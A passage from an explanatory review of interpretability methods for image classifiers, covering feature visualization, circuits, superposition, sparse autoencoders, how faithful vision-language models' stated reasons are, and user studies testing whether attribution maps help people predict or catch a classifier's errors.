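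Geirhos and colleagues accept that people may rarely face a network built to deceive them. Looking at the photographs that most excite unit A would also expose the trick, since they show feathers. But the group found a related problem in networks that nobody had manipulated. If an image made for a "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. Instead, such images activated largely different units.

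This result is more troubling than the one from the manipulated networks, because comparing the visualization with photographs doesn't resolve the problem. A feature visualization can correctly show one pattern that excites a unit without showing what excited the unit in a particular photograph. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the method is reliable only for a very small set of functions, unless the user already knows a lot about the network. They still consider it useful and hope it will be more reliable on networks with a more restricted structure.

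### How InceptionV1 detects cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used feature visualization but also studied circuits, small groups of units and the weights that connect them. Each unit in InceptionV1 takes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer and applies a ReLU. If we know what the earlier units respond to, we can use the weights to see how the network combines those features.

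One unit in a middle layer detects cars using signals from earlier units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection has a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so the weights also show where each part has to be. Windows raise the activation if they are near the top of the area the unit covers, and wheels if they are near the bottom.

Maps and edited pictures cannot provide this information. In the two-patch classifier, the connections would show whether the network used the bird-first or the water-first formula. A circuit also leads to testable predictions. If windows contribute to the car unit through certain weights, setting those weights to 0 should stop windows from affecting the unit.

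Olah and colleagues make their most thorough case for a family of units that detect curves at different angles. Their evidence includes images made to excite the units, photographs, artificial curves, and photographs rotated step by step until one unit stopped responding and the next became active. They also traced how earlier units for lines and simpler curves feed into the curve units, and how later units use curves to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and got a unit that behaved much like the original. The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* concludes that if these units have a second function, it would have to be rare.

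Few explanations of a neural network have this much support, but explaining a curve detector falls far short of explaining a label. The group spent thousands of hours studying individual units and still did not understand the role of many smaller weights. By 2020, they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units well. Even a complete account of the car unit would not explain why the network labelled a particular photograph "taxi" rather than "minivan".

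### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units have several unrelated meanings, and researchers call them polysemantic. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had something subtle in common, but the images generated to activate the unit showed whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts as separate patterns. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships between meanings.

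The car circuit suggests how this happens. InceptionV1 builds a unit that detects only cars, then spreads the information about cars over several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more properties than it has units.

A small example shows how that is possible. Suppose a layer has four units, and each property switches on two of them:

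| Property | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four units represent six properties, and each unit responds to three unrelated properties. A later unit can still detect cars by computing ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1), which is 1 for a car and 0 for any other single property. The scheme fails when several properties occur together, because a car and a dog switch on all four units, and so do a boat and a tree. Superposition therefore works best for properties that rarely appear in the same picture.

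In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether larger networks, which have more units, are easier to interpret. They showed people images that strongly or weakly excited a unit, then asked which of two new images would excite it more. Among nine networks, the larger ones were not easier to interpret, and none was easier than InceptionV1.

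The experiment measures how well people can understand single units from examples. If a network stores properties as combinations of units, single units could be confusing even though the right combinations would make sense. This is a reasonable defence of larger networks, but only if someone can find those combinations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It turns the activations x of one layer into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are 0, and then tries to reconstruct x from z:

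z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

reconstruction = Vz + b

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The second term favors using few features at a time, and λ sets its weight. Each number in z is one feature, and the matching column of V is its direction in the original layer. In the four-unit example, a successful autoencoder would have six features. It would describe a picture of a car with one active feature, "car", instead of two units with three meanings each.

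Stevens and colleagues used such an autoencoder to find the direction for blue feathers that changed a blue jay's label when they turned it down. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) made images to excite features in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Judged by eye, the images for autoencoder features were much clearer than those for single units. One feature produced diagonal strokes. The pictures that excited it most all had a diagonal composition, but their subjects differed, so the feature's meaning was hard to guess from them alone. The optimized images raised this feature's activation as high as 10.6, compared with 3 to 4 in normal use, so Geirhos and colleagues' concern about artificial images applies here too.

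A feature's clear meaning is not enough to show that it affects the label, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out about features whose top pictures all look alike. Reconstructing the activations well also does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were mostly the common ones.

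The group also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random or nearly random. These scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability test and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

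In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found clearer differences between trained and untrained autoencoders on image models by comparing features with properties that people had labelled. They trained autoencoders on the internal codes of CLIP and another image model, and looked for the features that best matched each property. Then they used an image generator to change one property at a time, for example from a plain belly to a striped one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. Trained autoencoders did much better than untrained ones, which showed little of the expected response. This is an easier comparison than the one by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept some parts of their autoencoders random but trained the rest on the data.

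Klotz and colleagues also found that, for one type of autoencoder trained on birds, the match with labelled properties improved with more features, up to 2,048, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger autoencoders had probably learned features that correlated with a property without representing it. For example, a feature for reeds might match "webbed feet" in a collection of photographs but would not respond if someone edited the feet.

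Researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a feature makes sense. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test developed for language models. A language model receives descriptions of image patches that activate a feature, generates an explanation of what the feature means, and uses it to predict how strongly new patches will activate the feature. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every autoencoder reconstructed at least 89% of the variation.

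These scores did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures Chiaburu and colleagues tried, including one designed to detect features with a single meaning. The new test is not a settled standard either. In a small survey, its scores correlated moderately with people's own guesses about two features (0.62 across 14 images), but the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The written descriptions of the patches also lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor description rather than a feature with no clear meaning.

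Researchers are also trying to connect such features across layers. *Cross-layer transcoders* predict what later layers do from a sparse set of features in earlier ones, so researchers can graph how features lead to an output. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) extends this approach from language models to vision transformers. The approach could eventually map whole networks, as Olah and colleagues did by hand for small circuits. But the graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the network, so researchers still have to check it against the original.

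In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic was shifting from seeking complete accounts of neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Partial accounts can still help find a particular shortcut. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize much of the research on explanations for having no clear purpose, but they exempt work on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

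### Reasons stated in words

A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, can answer the question "Why is this a waterbird?" It might write that the bird has webbed feet and a hooked beak. This answer is easier to read than a circuit, but it is another output of the network, not a record of how the network chose the label. The model may have learned from its training texts that people justify the label "waterbird" by mentioning feet and beaks.

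Researchers can test a model's stated reason for a label by changing the picture. Suppose the model labels a gull on a lake "waterbird" and the same gull in a forest "landbird", but its explanation mentions only the beak both times. Only the background changed, so it must have affected the label, but the explanations left it out. If the model does mention the lake, researchers still have to replace the lake to find out whether it affected the label.

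In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (2025), Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi ran a test of this kind by adding misleading cues to the text or the picture and checking whether the cues appeared in the models' written reasoning. Subtle cues in the picture rarely appeared there, even when the models were designed for step-by-step reasoning, while explicit cues in the text appeared more often. This is a serious limitation for image classification, because shortcuts such as a photographer's tag or a lake are usually in the picture.

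Telling a model which evidence to use doesn't solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-Thinking misclassified many pictures in the worst group of Waterbirds even when told to ignore the background. A written explanation that mentions only the bird would therefore be weak evidence that the model had followed that instruction.

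## Do explanations help people understand a classifier?

People can find an explanation clear and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do. Asking them whether they understand the classifier is a poor test, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may also satisfy them. A better test is whether they can predict the classifier's output on new images, tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or notice that it relies on a spurious feature they had no reason to suspect.

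User studies of explanations are rare. Only 11% of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed included one, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 (0.7%) of 18,254 papers mentioning explainability or interpretability reported a study with people. They looked for such studies only in the 253 papers whose wording suggested human involvement, so they may have missed some.

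### Predicting the classifier's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to learn how a classifier behaves. Participants studied 15 pictures in three sessions of five. They saw the classifier's label for each picture, and most groups also saw an attribution map. After each session, they predicted the labels of seven new pictures without any maps. The score for a type of map is

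usefulness = accuracy of people who saw the maps ÷ accuracy of people who saw no maps

There were three tasks, with about 240 participants each:

- The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, because its training data was biased.
- The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape.
- The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. It had mislabelled half of the pictures in the task.

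One group in each task saw maps that did not depend on the classifier and only marked what stands out in the picture.

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
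| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Maps clearly helped with the huskies. People who saw Grad-CAM maps predicted 82% of the labels correctly on average, compared with 62% for people who saw no maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The benefit was smaller for leaves, where the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no maps, and no map helped with the foxes.

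Colin and colleagues blame the fact that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is, a limitation Rudin also criticized. This hardly matters if a map highlights snow, but it does if the map highlights a fox's ears. As evidence, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The husky classifier followed a simple rule, whereas the ResNet-50's mistakes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 pictures. People who saw no maps improved with practice on huskies and leaves, but on foxes they scored 58.8% after both the first and third sessions.

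Colin and colleagues also found that a map's score on a deletion test did not predict how much it helped people. Some of the least useful maps had the best deletion scores, so a good score cannot replace a study with people. Faithfulness may still be important, since deletion tests are an imperfect measure of it.

If the missing information is what the classifier detects, explanations that show recurring visual patterns should help more than attribution maps. *CRAFT* (2022) tested this on the same three tasks. Its explanations, which combine such patterns with maps of where they appear, scored higher than every attribution map on the husky and leaf tasks.

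In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used similar tasks with 465 participants. Their method picks out the few internal units that are enough to produce the label, then blurs parts of the picture to find which regions activate them. It was significantly more useful than CRAFT on two tasks, one with huskies and wolves and the other with otters and beavers. On the task with foxes, none of the explanations helped people more than seeing no explanation. But this is weak support for the earlier result, because people who saw no explanations already predicted 84% to 89% of the labels correctly, leaving little room for improvement.

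### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone who uses a classifier's advice needs to know when to reject it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 small studies, with 950 participants in total, to test whether explanations help people do this. They compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three networks built to be explained. Most of the pictures showed birds that few people can identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

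In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also chose the species they thought the classifier had predicted. These are the results for birds:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
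|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the answer when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed the answer when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the right species when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the right species when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Chose the classifier's answer when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

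Participants believed most of the classifier's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a classifier even when it is mistaken. But they had no group that saw answers without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of this trust the explanations caused. They left this group out because the names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging the answers.

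The last two rows show that explaining a classifier's answer is different from correcting it. When the classifier was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps identified its answer about half the time but were hardly better than chance at identifying the right species. We would expect this even if the maps were faithful, because a faithful map shows the evidence for the classifier's answer whether or not that answer is correct, so people also need to know something about birds to spot the mistake.

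BagNet's results show that an exact explanation can be hard to read. BagNet always picks the class whose map has the highest total, so participants just had to find the map with the most red. They found it for only 50.4% of the pictures that BagNet got right and 30.0% of those it got wrong, probably because the maps for the leading classes looked similar.

Participants also rated how similar the prototypes were to the matching parts of the picture. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06) and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's either. This supports the earlier objection that such networks can match patches that do not look alike to people.

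*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not show people how these networks decide, because it sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. The simplification may have put the prototype networks at a disadvantage, but Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoTree because people in pilot studies found the full explanation overwhelming, which is a problem for a network designed to be understood.

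### Doctors who use a classifier's advice

The participants in HIVE were not bird experts, but doctors can compare an explanation with what they know about a disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital clinicians used case descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. They diagnosed two cases alone and six with AI predictions. Half of these predictions came from a standard model and half from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw maps of what the model had used.

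Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians could have noticed the problem. Yet the maps made up for only 2.3 points of the loss, an effect that was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), though a moderate benefit is still possible. The study does show that clinicians can follow bad advice even when they see a map that highlights the wrong evidence.

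*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with an AI model's predictions, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not significant, even though the surgeons saw them last and could have benefited from practice.

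Some studies report larger benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists judged 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. But they were seeing the same scans for the second time. The maps also showed them where the model had found evidence of a tumour, so the benefit may have come from the model's answer rather than an explanation of it. The neurosurgeon study separated the effect of the predictions from that of the explanations, and almost all of the gain came from the predictions.

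Counterfactual images may be easier to understand than maps. The systematic review describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to see explanations in the form of counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. Those who saw counterfactual images scored significantly higher on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and the measures included questionnaires about how they felt, so this is weaker evidence than a diagnosis task would provide.

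### Finding an unsuspected shortcut

In the husky task, participants had to work out what the classifier was doing, but an engineer who checks a new classifier may not know that anything is wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with 200 participants, using dog breed classifiers. The researchers trained some classifiers to associate one breed with a spurious feature, which was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the feature to a picture of another breed changed the label to the associated breed more than 85% of the time.

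The team warned only half of the groups about possible spurious features. Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named properties, or the training pictures that had most influenced the output. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
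|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the classifiers that used shortcuts. That conclusion is a little too harsh on SmoothGrad and TCAV. Participants who saw either of these explanations rated the shortcut classifier one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The explanations made people more cautious, although a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the classifier. Showing people influential training pictures did not help them tell the two classifiers apart.

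With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the shortcut classifier. TCAV has a built-in advantage here, because someone chooses the properties it tests. A high score for "text tag" is easy to interpret, but if that property isn't on the list, the scores for other properties do not reveal the shortcut. Maps, likewise, can only highlight a tag if the picture contains one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown spurious features. It tests how well explanations distinguish classifiers that rely on such a feature from those that do not. This is a useful way to check whether explanations contain the relevant information, but an engineer usually has only one classifier and must notice the problem without a sound one for comparison.

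When explanations helped people find a shortcut, the feature was visible, present in the pictures they examined, and separate from the object. Snow behind a husky and the source tag on a horse photograph both meet these conditions, while a blurred background is much harder to notice on a map. It also helps if people are looking for the classifier's rule, as the participants in the husky task and the researchers who found the horse tag were. The clinicians were instead trying to diagnose a patient. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each matters.

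### What users say about explanations

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of 34 researchers and practitioners said that explanation methods had helped significantly (15) or moderately (11). But eight had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were, and only four had run a user study. More people chose a method because it was easy to use (18) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported it (10).

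These opinions are some evidence that explanations are useful. Over half of the respondents used them to debug models, and even an unfaithful map can help with debugging if it gives an engineer an idea that a later test confirms. But the survey does not separate such cases from those in which an explanation merely looked convincing. Another common goal was to increase trust (58.8%), which an explanation can do without being right. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that in earlier research some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

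HIVE provides more evidence that people overestimate their understanding. Participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after finishing the task, but 3.5 after seeing their results. They still liked having explanations. On average, they would have switched to a classifier without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk situations and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

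Some new studies still measure only opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but not whether people can predict what the classifier will do.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define what explanations are for and how to test them before inventing more methods. They also discuss three opposing views. The first is that current methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should look for new ones. The second is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, while theory could take years. The third is that agreement on foundations may emerge from practice, as much of deep learning worked before anyone could explain why. They reply that deep learning had a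 clear measure of progress, predictive accuracy, and that explanation research has no equivalent.

Task-based studies could provide such a measure, and they are not very expensive. Colin and colleagues report that testing one method on one task costs $50, and Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a study with 50 participants. According to Kim and colleagues, the main obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design a good study.

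AI models might eventually replace some participants in these studies. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models that process both images and text the same tasks as people in five earlier studies, none of them about image classifiers. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. In one study, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data and did best with a combination of statistics about the data and SHAP scores. Twelve of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five.

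Kenny and colleagues point out that an AI model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong, provided that its errors are similar for all the explanations. If people do almost equally well with two explanations, a small difference in the errors can reverse their order. This would be a problem for comparing many attribution maps, such as occlusion and SmoothGrad, which had usefulness scores of 1.22 and 1.20 in the husky task.
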